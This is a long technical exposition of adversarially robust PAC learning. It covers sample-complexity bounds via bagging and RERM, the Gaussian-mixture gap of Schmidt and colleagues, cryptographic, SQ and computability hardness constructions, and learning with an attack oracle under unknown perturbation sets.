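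The proof bounds the number of leave-one-out errors on a sample of m examples that some classifier in H labels robustly. For each i, the vote is trained on the other m − 1 examples and tested on example i. It makes an error if it misclassifies some z in U(xᵢ), and zᵢ denotes one such altered input. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that the total number of errors, q, is at most 60d, however large m is.

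The first step is to count how often the RERM classifiers are wrong on the inputs zᵢ. For each of the q errors, the vote trained without example i is wrong on zᵢ. The classifiers in that vote come from the subsets that omit example i, which are half of the 2^m subsets. At least half of these classifiers must be wrong on zᵢ, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong there. An average subset therefore produces a classifier that is wrong on at least q/4 of these inputs.

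Let g be the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong on at least q/5 of the q inputs. Each of these classifiers is wrong on at most q inputs, and each of the others on fewer than q/5, so the average number of errors is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. This average must be at least q/4, so g is at least 1/16.

The next step is to record the pattern of errors each classifier makes on the q inputs. Because H has VC dimension d, Sauer's lemma implies that the number of different patterns, M, is at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. At least 2^m/16 subsets produce patterns with q/5 or more errors, so one such pattern must come from at least 2^m/(16M) subsets.

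But few subsets can produce the same pattern with many errors. If a classifier is wrong on zᵢ, its training subset must have omitted example i, because RERM would otherwise have made it correct throughout U(xᵢ). A subset that produces a pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore omit all of the corresponding examples. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so. Putting the two counts together gives

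2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q can't be large. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction occurs for every larger d when q = 60d. The constant 60 isn't the best possible. For d = 1, the number of patterns is at most q + 1, and using this bound in the first inequality lowers the limit from 60 to 48.

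The examples are independent draws from D, so a removed example is as good a test as a new one, and the bound also holds for new inputs. When the learner trains on m − 1 examples, its expected robust error is at most 60d/m. For d = 10, about 12,000 examples are enough to keep the expected robust error to 5%, no matter where the adversary can move the inputs.

This bound holds on average over samples, but PAC learning requires success with probability 1 − δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore applied binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then took a majority vote of the resulting votes. If this final vote is wrong on some z, at least half of the earlier votes are wrong there, so its robust error is at most twice their average robust error. A known argument shows that this average is small with high probability, which gives the rate (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

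A similar counting proof also shows when a proper learner can succeed. For some classes, the majority vote of several members is itself a member. The vote of several threshold classifiers, for example, is the threshold at their median cut-off. The projection number k of a class measures how far it departs from this. It is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for any collection of members, some member agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with it. Thresholds have k = 2. Hanneke and Shaeiri gave a proper robust learner that needs on the order of

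(k·d·log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. In the class with 300 inputs, k is at least the number of classifiers. If all of them vote, the majority answers 1 everywhere, yet each member disagrees with it on some input where no other member does. For the combined class, k is infinite, so the bound doesn't contradict the failure of proper learning.

### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, a plain majority vote isn't good enough, because its error can be twice the average error of the predictors that vote. This doubling only changes a constant in the realizable case, but an agnostic learner must come within ε of the best robust error R*, and 2R* can exceed that limit.

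Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore kept the share of votes for the label 1 as a score and learned where to set the cut-off. Their learner computes the scores from the first two thirds of the sample and uses the last third to choose the cut-off with the fewest robust errors. For each example, only the highest score in U(x) matters if the label is 0, and only the lowest if it is 1, so choosing the cut-off is an ordinary threshold problem with VC dimension 1.

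With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting robust error is at most

R* + C·[ √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ],

where C is a constant. The number of examples is never more than order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², as in ordinary agnostic learning, and it is smaller when R* is small. If both R* and ε are 1%, for example, the part that depends on d is proportional to 100d instead of 10,000d.

Montasser also obtained an agnostic result by combining the realizable learner with the reduction from the 2019 paper. That bound has an extra factor of log²m, which is about 190 for a million examples.

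No learner can improve on the rates of Hanneke and Shaeiri by more than a constant factor for all perturbation maps, because robust learning includes PAC learning as a special case. Their method also gives a short new proof of Hanneke's 2015 theorem for PAC learning.

### How many calls to RERM?

The exact version of binomial bagging runs RERM 2^m times, which is infeasible for even a hundred examples. In both papers, the learner avoids this by drawing random resamples or subsets. With enough of them, the vote shares are close to their exact values on every input at once, and the number needed is again proportional to d*. Montasser's realizable learner makes O(d* + log(1/δ)) calls to RERM. The calls don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting.

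The number of examples thus no longer depends on the dual dimension d*, but the number of calls still does. Montasser proved that this dependence is unavoidable for a learner that can access the class H only through RERM. For every d and every sample size m, there are classes of VC dimension d with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that makes d* − 1 calls has robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3. When d is 10, for example, 2,046 calls can be too few, whatever the number of examples. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, a vote of three ERM classifiers achieves the optimal rate for every d.

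The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why two calls can fail. Suppose the learner receives the classifiers f₁ and f₂. The class is so large that neither is likely to be the target, the classifier with zero robust error. Montasser's construction contains an input u that every classifier except f₁ labels 1, and an input v that every classifier except f₂ labels 0. So f₁ labels both inputs 0, and f₂ labels both 1. The target labels u 1 and v 0, but the learner can't tell the two inputs apart, so if it guesses, it is wrong half the time.

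A third classifier f₃ would label u as 1 and v as 0, so the majority vote of the three would be correct on both inputs. For larger d, each such input has up to 2^d − 1 exceptions instead of one, so two inputs together can neutralise 2(2^d − 1) = d* − 1 classifiers.

More training data doesn't help, because Montasser's construction uses more classifiers and inputs as the number of training examples, m, grows. The construction also randomly shuffles the inputs within many separate blocks, and a test input nearly always comes from a block absent from the training sample.

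Three classifiers are enough in PAC learning because their vote only has to be right on the test input. A robust vote has to be right on all of U(x), and the adversary can search that set for a point where the few classifiers are wrong together. The increase is modest for many natural classes, such as linear classifiers, for which Montasser gives d* = d. The count treats each RERM call as a single step, although computing one RERM classifier can take a very long time.

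### A distribution on which robustness costs more

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues described a simple distribution for which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. This well-known result may seem to contradict the 2026 theorems. They wanted to explain why an adversarially trained network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly was robustly correct on only 47% of the test images.

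In their model, an input consists of n numbers. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is y·θ plus independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate. The vector θ is unknown and has length √n, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to n^(1/4), which is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but the noise largely cancels out when a classifier adds up all n coordinates.

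A single example (x₁, y₁) is enough for ordinary learning. The learner uses w = y₁x₁ as its weights and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. Suppose n = 10,000, σ = 6 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. Then y(w·x) is typically 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,700, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.3% of inputs.

If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ρ = 0.25, it can lower y(w·x) by up to ρ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as with any linear classifier. When the weights come from one noisy example, that sum is about 48,500, so the adversary can lower y(w·x) by about 12,100. This is more than the typical value of y(w·x), which is 10,000, and the robust error is about 72%. Averaging yx over ten examples removes much of the noise in the weights. The adversary can then lower y(w·x) by only about 4,300, and the robust error is almost zero.

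Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed ρ of at most 1/4, averaging works once the number of examples is of order ρ²√n, and that every learner needs at least order ρ²√n/log n examples. If n grows by a factor of 100, robust learning therefore needs about ten times as many examples, ignoring the logarithmic factor, while ordinary learning still needs only one.

This is consistent with the 2026 theorems because those compare worst cases. Linear classifiers on n numbers have VC dimension n + 1, so both ordinary and robust learning need on the order of n examples on the hardest distributions. On the Gaussian mixture, ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning about √n. With n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, that is 1 example for ordinary learning and 100 for robust learning, compared with 10,000 for either in the worst case. A distribution-free theorem can show that robust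 learning doesn't need far more than 10,000 examples, but it doesn't limit the gap between ordinary and robust learning on the mixture.

The gap also depends on details of the distribution that make no difference to ordinary learning. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, each coordinate is either 1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its label slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning. Learning a robust linear classifier takes at least on the order of √n/log n examples, even if the adversary can change each coordinate only by an amount of order n^(−1/4). But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, it undoes every change smaller than 1, and one example is enough for robust learning too. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that this is one reason robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

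### Tolerance and unlabelled data

Before 2026, theorists tried to reduce the number of examples needed by relaxing the problem. In tolerant robust learning, which Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced, the adversary can move an input by up to r, but the learner only has to compete with the best classifier against a slightly stronger adversary, who can move it by up to (1 + α)r. The best earlier bound that Montasser cites contains the term d·n·log(1 + 1/α), where n is the dimension of the inputs. For 32-by-32-pixel colour images and α = 0.1, n·log(1 + 1/α) is over 7,000. The new theorems remove this factor and need no tolerance.

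Tolerance may still allow simpler learners. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite work in which a variant of RERM succeeds under additional geometric conditions, and a simple, almost proper learner succeeds without those conditions. Fully proper tolerant learning is still impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1.

*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) showed that unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed, even in the worst case. The number of labelled examples then depends on a different dimension, VC_U, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which H can realise every labelling while giving a constant label to each input's whole perturbation set. VC_U is never larger than d and can be much smaller. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with an adversary that can move an input by a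 straight-line distance of up to 0.1, VC_U is 100 however many coordinates the inputs have, while the VC dimension for 32-by-32 colour pictures is 3,073.

In the first stage, the learner uses the labelled examples to learn a classifier h₁ with low ordinary error, counting a member of H as wrong on x if its answer changes anywhere in U(x). This counting rule reduces the dimension from d to VC_U. In the second stage, the learner labels a large unlabelled sample with h₁ and runs an agnostic robust learner on the result. If h₁ mislabels at most ε/3 of inputs, the best classifier in H has a robust error of at most ε/3 on the new labels. The second stage adds at most ε/3, and the mistakes of h₁ add up to another ε/3, so the final robust error is at most ε.

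Attias and colleagues noted that any better robust learner directly improves the second stage. With the 2019 learner, this stage needed on the order of d·d*/ε unlabelled examples, up to logarithmic factors. The agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri reduces this to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because the best robust error in the second stage is at most ε/3.

The saving is smaller if no classifier in H has zero robust error. When the lowest robust error in H is η, the two-stage learner guarantees only a robust error of at most 3η + ε. To reach η + ε, a learner can need as many labels as the known lower bound for fully labelled data, even if it knows the distribution of the inputs exactly. Proper learners can still fail when given unlabelled data, because the argument with 3m inputs still applies.

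### The rate for one fixed perturbation map

The bound (d + log(1/δ))/ε is optimal for a learner that must handle every perturbation map, but a particular map can make the problem much easier. In an extreme example from Montasser and colleagues, H contains every function on an infinite set, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary can turn any input into any other. Only the two constant classifiers can then have a robust error below 1, so in the realizable case a single example shows which of them is correct.

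The difficulty therefore depends on H and U together. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) constructed a learner that is essentially the best possible for each pair of H and U. It uses a graph whose vertices are all data sets of a given size that some classifier in H labels robustly. An edge joins two data sets if they share all but one example, the two remaining examples have opposite labels, and the adversary can turn both of their inputs into the same z. A learner trained on the shared examples can label z correctly for only one of the two data sets, so its predictions give every edge a direction.

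The learner's robust error depends on how many examples in a data set have an edge that points the wrong way. Montasser proves in the thesis that any learner with low robust error yields edge directions that keep this number small at every vertex. The optimal learner uses the directions that minimize the largest such number.

The 2022 paper also used this graph to define a dimension that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable with respect to U. Montasser's 2026 theorem implies the paper's conjecture that this dimension is at most proportional to d. Another conjecture from the paper, about how the optimal number of examples for a fixed pair depends on such a dimension, is still open.

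## Can a robust classifier exist and still be too hard to find?

The theorems on sample size put no limit on the learner's computing time. A learner could have enough data to identify a robust classifier and still take millions of years to compute it. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples may exist because robust classifiers are so hard to find computationally.

### Four explanations of adversarial examples

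They considered four possible reasons why every known kind of classifier is vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
4. An efficient algorithm exists, but nobody has discovered it yet.

The first explanation has some mathematical support. Fawzi and others showed that when a smooth function generates data from random Gaussian numbers, fairly small changes to those numbers can fool any classifier. But people recognise photographs despite small changes to the pixels, so a robust classifier for photographs seems to exist.

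Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian mixture, on which robust learning needs about √n times as many examples as ordinary learning, supports the second explanation. Bubeck and colleagues answered it with an upper bound. Suppose a finite set F of classifiers contains, for every pair of distributions (D₀, D₁) in a task's family, one whose robust error is at most α on each label. RERM over F then reaches a robust error of at most α + β with a number of examples of order

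(α + β) · ln|F| / β².

For any one classifier, the robust error on the sample is close to the true robust error, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. With enough examples, this holds for all the classifiers in F at once, so the classifier with the lowest robust error on the sample has nearly the lowest true robust error in F.

If α = 0, the expression is ln|F|/β. For 2^1000 classifiers and β = 5%, it comes to about 14,000, so even a huge set of candidates needs only a moderate amount of data. Bubeck and colleagues extended the bound to inputs generated, at least approximately, by a neural network. The number of examples then grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers.

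RERM's failure on some classes of VC dimension 1 doesn't contradict this bound, because the bound depends on the number of classifiers. For the class with 300 inputs, the logarithm of that number is about 188, so the expression gives about 750 examples for a robust error of 25%, whereas RERM had only 100.

### Two distributions hidden in a random subspace

To show that the third explanation is possible, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that SQ algorithms can't learn robustly. The construction starts with two distributions on a line that are hard to tell apart by averages. In a small version, inputs with label 0 are −1 or 1, with probability 1/2 each. Inputs with label 1 are 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each.

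For both labels, the averages of x, x² and x³, called the first three moments, are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a standard Gaussian. The labels first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for label 0 and 3 for label 1. Yet the points for the two labels are always at least 0.73 apart, so a classifier based on their positions still labels x correctly after any change of up to 0.36.

With ten points for one label and eleven for the other, the first 19 moments match. Adding points makes more moments match, but the gaps shrink like one over the square root of the number of matching moments. Bubeck and colleagues also blur every point slightly to make the distributions smooth.

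The next step is to hide these distributions in n-dimensional space. Along one secret direction, the inputs follow the pattern for their label, and in every perpendicular direction they are Gaussian noise. A learner that knows the secret direction can read off the label, but one that examines a random direction finds almost no difference between the labels. For n = 10,000, the overlap between two random directions is typically about 0.01. In the small version, the fourth moments along a random direction then differ by only 2 × 0.01⁴, or 0.00000002. When 19 moments match, the first difference is in the 20th moment, and the same overlap shrinks that difference by a factor of 10^40.

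The full construction uses a secret subspace with several directions. An adversary must then alter most of the hidden coordinates to make an input with one label look like an input with the other, so a robust classifier can withstand larger changes.

The proof that this is hard for SQ algorithms resembles the one for parity functions. The family contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each query can detect only a tiny share of them. For the rest, the oracle can answer as if inputs with either label were plain Gaussian noise, so the learner needs exponentially many queries.

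So far, even ordinary learning is hard. Bubeck and colleagues made it easy by adding a coordinate that is 0 for label 0 and a small number s for label 1. A faint mark that a hospital prints on the scans of patients it has already diagnosed would have the same effect. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to label every input correctly, but an adversary that can change an input by more than s can reset the coordinate to 0. A robust classifier must still give the right label after that change, so anyone who had one could solve the original hard problem by setting the extra coordinate to 0.

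The theorem holds for every sufficiently small s and γ, where γ is a parameter that controls the size of the changes a robust classifier can withstand. It gives a family of pairs of distributions on inputs with n coordinates. Almost all the inputs have length at most of order √n, and the following statements hold:

- A learner can find an accurate linear classifier in polynomial time.
- Order n examples are enough to learn a classifier with a robust error of at most 1% on each label, against changes with a straight-line length of up to order √(1/γ).
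- For any adversary with a budget above s, an SQ learner needs at least 2^(n^a) queries to reach a robust error of 1%, even if the tolerance is as fine as 2^(−n^b).

Here a and b are positive constants, and b depends on γ. Estimating averages this precisely from data would take exponentially many examples, so the theorem gives the SQ learner far better information than any real sample could. A very weak adversary can still defeat this learner, although the best classifier withstands a much stronger one. Even the stronger adversary's changes are small compared with the inputs. If γ stays fixed, their size is constant, whereas a typical input with 10,000 coordinates has a length of about 100.

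The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples in ways an SQ learner can't. One is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues couldn't prove that it fails, but they expect it to need exponentially many examples because the distances from a new input to the training inputs have very similar distributions for both labels.

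They also argued that a fast algorithm for their task would be a remarkable breakthrough, because in 2018 the only known problems with both an exponential SQ lower bound and a fast algorithm, such as learning parity functions, involved linear equations over finite fields. That argument is weaker now that the LLL algorithm has solved some real-valued problems that are hard for SQ algorithms. But LLL needs data with almost no noise, so it probably doesn't work on this task, where the points are blurred.

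### Hardness from cryptography

A second construction covers all efficient algorithms but relies on a cryptographic assumption. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) bases it on a pseudo-random generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits.

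Suppose inputs labeled 0 are random 1,000-bit strings, and inputs labeled 1 are outputs of a generator with 500-bit seeds. The generator has at most 2^500 outputs, so a random string has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being within 100 flips of any of them. A classifier that answers 1 whenever the input is within 50 flips of an output is therefore almost always correct, even if an adversary may flip any 50 bits. But this classifier has to search up to 2^500 seeds, and no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing.

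The 2019 version by Bubeck and colleagues uses a generator with a secret key so that an efficient robust classifier exists. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get a number N. It then repeatedly takes square roots modulo N and outputs one bit of each result. Anyone who knows p and q can recognise its outputs, but the quadratic residuosity assumption implies that they look random to everyone else. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell which numbers are squares modulo N without the factors of N.

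Each N defines a different pair of distributions. The key has only order n bits, so order n examples contain enough information to identify it. As before, an extra bit reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy.

Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan pointed out a gap in this construction. The key makes it easy to recognise an intact output, but not one the adversary has altered. A classifier could try undoing every possible change, but this is practical only for a few flips, because a 1,000-bit string has about 166 million sets of three positions and more than 10^23 sets of ten. An error-correcting code closes the gap by adding redundant bits that let a decoder quickly reverse many flips.

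Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, used such codes to weaken the assumption to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. From these, cryptographers can build a function F that uses a secret key to assign a random-looking bit F(x) to every string x. An input with label 0 encodes x together with F(x), and an input with label 1 encodes x together with the opposite bit. As before, each input also includes an extra bit that reveals the label.

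A classifier with the key can decode the input, compute F(x) and compare, and it withstands flips in an eighth of all the bits. A learner without the key can rely on the extra bit until the adversary erases it. After that, it has to predict F(x), and no efficient learner can do better than guessing.

Degwekar and colleagues also replaced F with a function that no efficient algorithm can predict, with or without a key. Such functions can be proved to exist without relying on any unproved assumption. A robust classifier then exists, but any such classifier is too slow to use. The original four explanations did not include this possibility.

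Their most surprising task uses a random linear code, a set of bit strings that contains the sum, modulo 2, of any two of its members. Inputs with label 0 are members of the code, and inputs with label 1 are members with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, a learner can recover the code exactly by Gaussian elimination, then classify unaltered inputs and generate new examples of either label. But if the adversary flips some bits at random, elimination no longer works, and the task becomes learning parity functions with noise, which cryptographers conjecture to be hard. A learner can thus be able to generate new examples and still be unable to find a robust classifier.

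*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) explores whether hardness might also help the defender by preventing attackers from finding adversarial examples.

### Turning any hard PAC problem into a hard robust one

In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues gave a simpler proof that does not use cryptography. They assumed only that some class is hard to PAC learn, and used that class to construct a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary way but hard to learn robustly.

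Suppose the adversary may flip k bits. The new task writes every bit of x 2k + 1 times in a row and adds the label c(x) at the end. For k = 1, the input 101 with label 1 becomes

111 000 111 1.

Ordinary learning is trivial because a classifier can read the label from the last bit. A robust classifier also exists, which ignores the last bit, recovers x by taking the majority in each block, and computes c(x). Flipping k bits can't change the majority in a block of 2k + 1 copies of the same bit. If C is finite and computing time is unlimited, on the order of (ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to learn such a classifier.

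Now suppose an efficient algorithm could learn this task robustly. It would also solve the original PAC problem, as follows:

1. Take ordinary labelled examples of c and rewrite each one in the new form. The learner can do this because it knows their labels.
2. Run the robust learner on the rewritten examples to get a classifier f.
3. To classify a new x, repeat its bits, put a 0 at the end and apply f.

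The string in the last step is correct if c(x) = 0, and if c(x) = 1 only its last bit is wrong, which is a change the adversary could have made. So f's output must be correct in both cases, except on the small share of inputs where f isn't robust. An efficient robust learner would therefore give an efficient PAC learner for C, which contradicts the assumption.

The result holds for both the constant-in-the-ball and the exact-in-the-ball definition, because k flips never change the true label. With plain repetition, the adversary can flip only about one bit in 2n, or one in 2,000 for original inputs of 1,000 bits. Gourdeau and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can raise this share.

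The hardness results rest on different assumptions:

| Construction | Assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace (Bubeck and colleagues) | None, but it covers only SQ algorithms | Nothing, though a non-SQ algorithm could still solve the task |
| Blum–Blum–Shub generator (Bubeck and colleagues) | Recognising squares modulo N is hard without its factors | A fast factoring algorithm |
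| Encoded random-looking bits (Degwekar and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | A fast way to invert every easily computed function |
| Random linear codes (Degwekar and colleagues) | Learning parity with noise is hard, even at low noise rates | A fast algorithm for noisy parity at those rates |
| Repeated bits (Gourdeau and colleagues) | Some class is hard to PAC learn | An efficient PAC learner for every such class |

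The repeated-bits construction relies on the weakest assumption of the four, that hard PAC problems exist. The existence of one-way functions implies this, but researchers believe that the converse is false. A fast factoring algorithm, including one for a large quantum computer, would break the Blum–Blum–Shub construction but would not affect the repeated-bits argument.

### Classes with efficient robust learners

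For linear classifiers, RERM is efficient when a fast procedure can separate points from U(x). The 2020 algorithm of Montasser and colleagues uses convexity. If two weight vectors are robustly correct on all the training examples, so is every weighted average of them.

The ellipsoid method finds a point in such a convex set by repeatedly shrinking the region that could contain it. At each step, it proposes a weight vector w and looks for an allowed change that makes w misclassify a training example. If a change producing the input z does this, then y(w·z) is at most zero, but every robustly correct weight vector makes this value positive. The learner can therefore discard w and every other weight vector that gives an equal or lower value. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of coordinates and the number of bits needed to write down the weights.

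The condition on U(x) is close to necessary. Montasser and colleagues proved that any fast method for checking whether a linear classifier is robust at x also gives a fast, approximate way to separate points from U(x).

When some labels are wrong, there may be no weight vector that fits them all, so the algorithm minimises a specially designed loss instead. Let t be the margin y(w·x) divided by the largest amount by which the adversary can lower it. The classifier is robustly correct when t is above 1. The loss is

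λ(1 − t) if t > 1, and (1 − λ)(1 − t) otherwise,

where λ is close to the noise rate η.

Suppose η = λ = 0.1, and an input with the correct label has t = 3 and a loss of −0.2. If the label is flipped, t is −3 and the loss is 3.6. The average loss is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.18. It is also 0.18 at t = 10 and at every other t above 1. At t = 0.5, where the adversary can cause an error, it rises to 0.54. Minimising the average loss therefore favours weights that put inputs where the adversary can't cause an error, and a flipped label far from the boundary doesn't distort the result.

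The loss is convex, so a standard gradient method can minimise it in polynomial time. The guarantee applies to an adversary slightly weaker than the one the true classifier withstands, for example one with 99% of that adversary's budget.

This success depends on the noise being random. In the agnostic case, even ordinary learning of linear classifiers is computationally intractable, according to earlier work that Montasser and colleagues cite. They also cite a result about a slightly richer class, which compares a quadratic polynomial with a threshold. Ordinary learning of this class is efficient, but robust learning against small changes to every coordinate is intractable unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Quadratic classifiers are a natural class, so robust learning can be hard outside the tasks built from codes and generators.

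### Making ordinary learners robust

Practitioners already have many good algorithms for ordinary learning, so a general method for making them robust would be useful. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro) gives one for the realizable case.

Their method adds every allowed perturbation of each training input to the data, with the original label. It then uses boosting to combine ordinary classifiers until their majority vote is correct on the whole enlarged set. This procedure takes the place of RERM. An outer round of boosting runs it on many small subsets of the original examples and combines the results, which ensures the final vote also works on new inputs.

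With m examples and at most |U| perturbations of each, the number of calls to the ordinary learner is of order

(ln m + ln|U|)² + ln(1/δ).

For 1,000 examples with a million perturbations each and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 430, up to a constant factor. Some dependence on |U| is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, any such method needs at least ln|U|/ln(2/ε) calls. In this example, that is four calls if ε = 5%.

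The number of examples needed doesn't depend on |U|, but the running time does if the learner has to list every perturbation. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so if each could take 17 values after the attack, the list would have 17^3072 entries. The learner can avoid the list if it can quickly sample perturbations with the weights that boosting assigns. Without such a sampler, it can use an attack procedure that finds mistakes instead of the list, provided the ordinary learner works online, meaning it revises its classifier after each mistake and makes a limited number of mistakes in total.

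This method is consistent with the hardness results, even though ordinary learning is easy on the original data in all those tasks. The method requires an ordinary learner that works for every distribution, because boosting trains it on altered inputs. In the task with repeated bits, reading the last bit works only on unaltered inputs. Once the adversary has erased that bit, ordinary learning is as hard as the original PAC problem.

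Montasser noted in 2026 that bagging turns an efficient RERM algorithm into an efficient robust learner in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the learner also needs a fast way to check whether a classifier is robust on a given example. The learner calls RERM on the order of d* times, which is manageable for n-bit inputs because d* is then at most n. Splitting d* classifiers in every possible way takes 2^(d*) different inputs, and there are only 2^n.

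This helps show where the difficulty lies in the task with repeated bits. If RERM were efficient there, bagging would give an efficient robust learner, which the hardness result rules out. So finding a classifier that is robust on the training data must be intractable, even without requiring it to be robust on new inputs.

### When no program can learn robustly

For some tasks, no program can learn robustly, even with unlimited time. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) constructed a class that a program can learn in the ordinary sense and that is robustly learnable in principle, but that no program can learn robustly in the agnostic case.

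Their example uses the fact that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. For each formula, the construction has three inputs, A, B and C. Their labels and perturbations are as follows:

| Input | Probability | Label | What the adversary can turn it into |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | Any number that stands for a proof |
| B | 1/6 | 1 | Nothing else |
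| C | 1/3 | 0 | B, or any number that stands for a proof of this formula |

If the formula has a proof, the adversary can turn both A and C into the number for that proof, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both. The best choice is to give up on C and label B as 1, which leaves a robust error of 1/3.

If the formula has no proof, a classifier can be robustly correct on both A and C. It must then label B as 0, because the adversary can turn C into B. The classifier's robust error is only 1/6, the probability of B. A robust learner that comes close enough to the best error must therefore label B as 1 when a proof exists and as 0 when none does. A program that did this for every formula would solve the undecidable problem.

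The adversary is simple, since a program can easily check whether a given number encodes a proof of a given formula. Learning is hard because the learner would have to search through infinitely many possible proofs.

Gourdeau and colleagues also proved that being able to compute whether a classifier is robust on a given example is neither necessary nor sufficient for a computable robust learner. When this can be computed and a program can list the classifiers in H, the learner can solve the realizable case of RERM by trying them one by one until it finds one with no robust training errors. In the agnostic case, there may be no such classifier, and the learner may never be able to determine that it has already found the best one.

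These obstacles arise only when perturbation sets are infinite. A digital image has finitely many altered versions, so a program could in principle check them all, and the practical limit is computing time.

### Are natural tasks hard?

In most of the hard tasks, a fragile cue makes ordinary learning easy, but without that cue the problem is hard by design. Bubeck and colleagues said the most important question for their thesis was whether their result extends to natural distributions. That question is hard to state precisely because researchers don't agree on what the distribution of natural images looks like.

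The theorems also describe how computing time grows as inputs get larger. The SQ bound of 2^(n^a) queries doesn't specify a, so it gives no estimate for images of a particular size. Whether the bound applies to gradient descent depends on batch size and precision, as with parity functions.

Degwekar and colleagues argued that natural tasks may be easier. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, it can be used to build a one-way function and, under further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. In the proof, an efficient adversary alters the inputs with each label, producing two distributions. The robust classifier can still tell them apart, so they are very different, but no efficient algorithm can learn to distinguish them. Cryptographers already knew how to build one-way functions from such pairs of distributions.

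Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if cryptography arose from classifying photographs. They therefore suggested the fourth explanation, that for natural tasks where a robust classifier exists, an efficient way to find it probably exists too.

This is a fairly weak reason for hope, because the theorem assumes that a single efficient way of altering inputs defeats every classifier that can be learned efficiently. Practical attacks usually tailor the change to one network, for example by following its gradients. If every network that training can find has its own weaknesses, robust learning could be intractable for photographs without producing any cryptography.

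## What can be guaranteed when the attacker is not held to a known set of changes?

In the theorems so far, the learner knows the perturbation map U, but a real attacker doesn't reveal which changes it will use. A defender may want a classifier that withstands every change too small for a person to notice. Nobody can specify the full set of such changes, so training usually relies on a simpler set, such as small changes to each pixel.

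Researchers have dropped the assumption of a known set of changes U in several ways. Some let the learner find out about U from successful attacks. Others allow any test input but let the classifier decline to answer. A third group limits the attacker's computing power.

### Learning from an attacker

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that has ordinary training examples and can call a perfect attack oracle. The oracle takes a classifier g and an example (x, y), and either returns a z in U(x) that g gets wrong or confirms that there is none. The same algorithm therefore works for every kind of change. To guard against several kinds at once, the learner can call one oracle for each.

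The number of calls depends on the Littlestone dimension L of the class H, a quantity from online learning. An online learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then sees the correct one. An adversary chooses the inputs, but some classifier in H has to fit all the labels. L is the number of mistakes that the best learner makes in the worst case. If H consists of 1,024 thresholds, a learner can predict the label given by most of the thresholds that fit the labels so far. It then makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of those thresholds. For all thresholds on the real line, L is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1, because the adversary can keep forcing mistakes with inputs closer and closer to the true cut-off, as with local queries.

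Every perturbation that the oracle returns is a mistake in this sense. In the realizable case, some classifier in H gives z the label y, so the learner can pass (z, y) to an online learner as a corrected example. CycleRobust goes through the training set, submits each example to the oracle with the current classifier, and updates the classifier whenever the oracle finds an error. It stops after a full pass without errors. It makes at most L updates, so m training examples take at most about m(L + 1) oracle calls, or 11,000 for m = 1,000 and L = 10. To reach a robust error of ε, it needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

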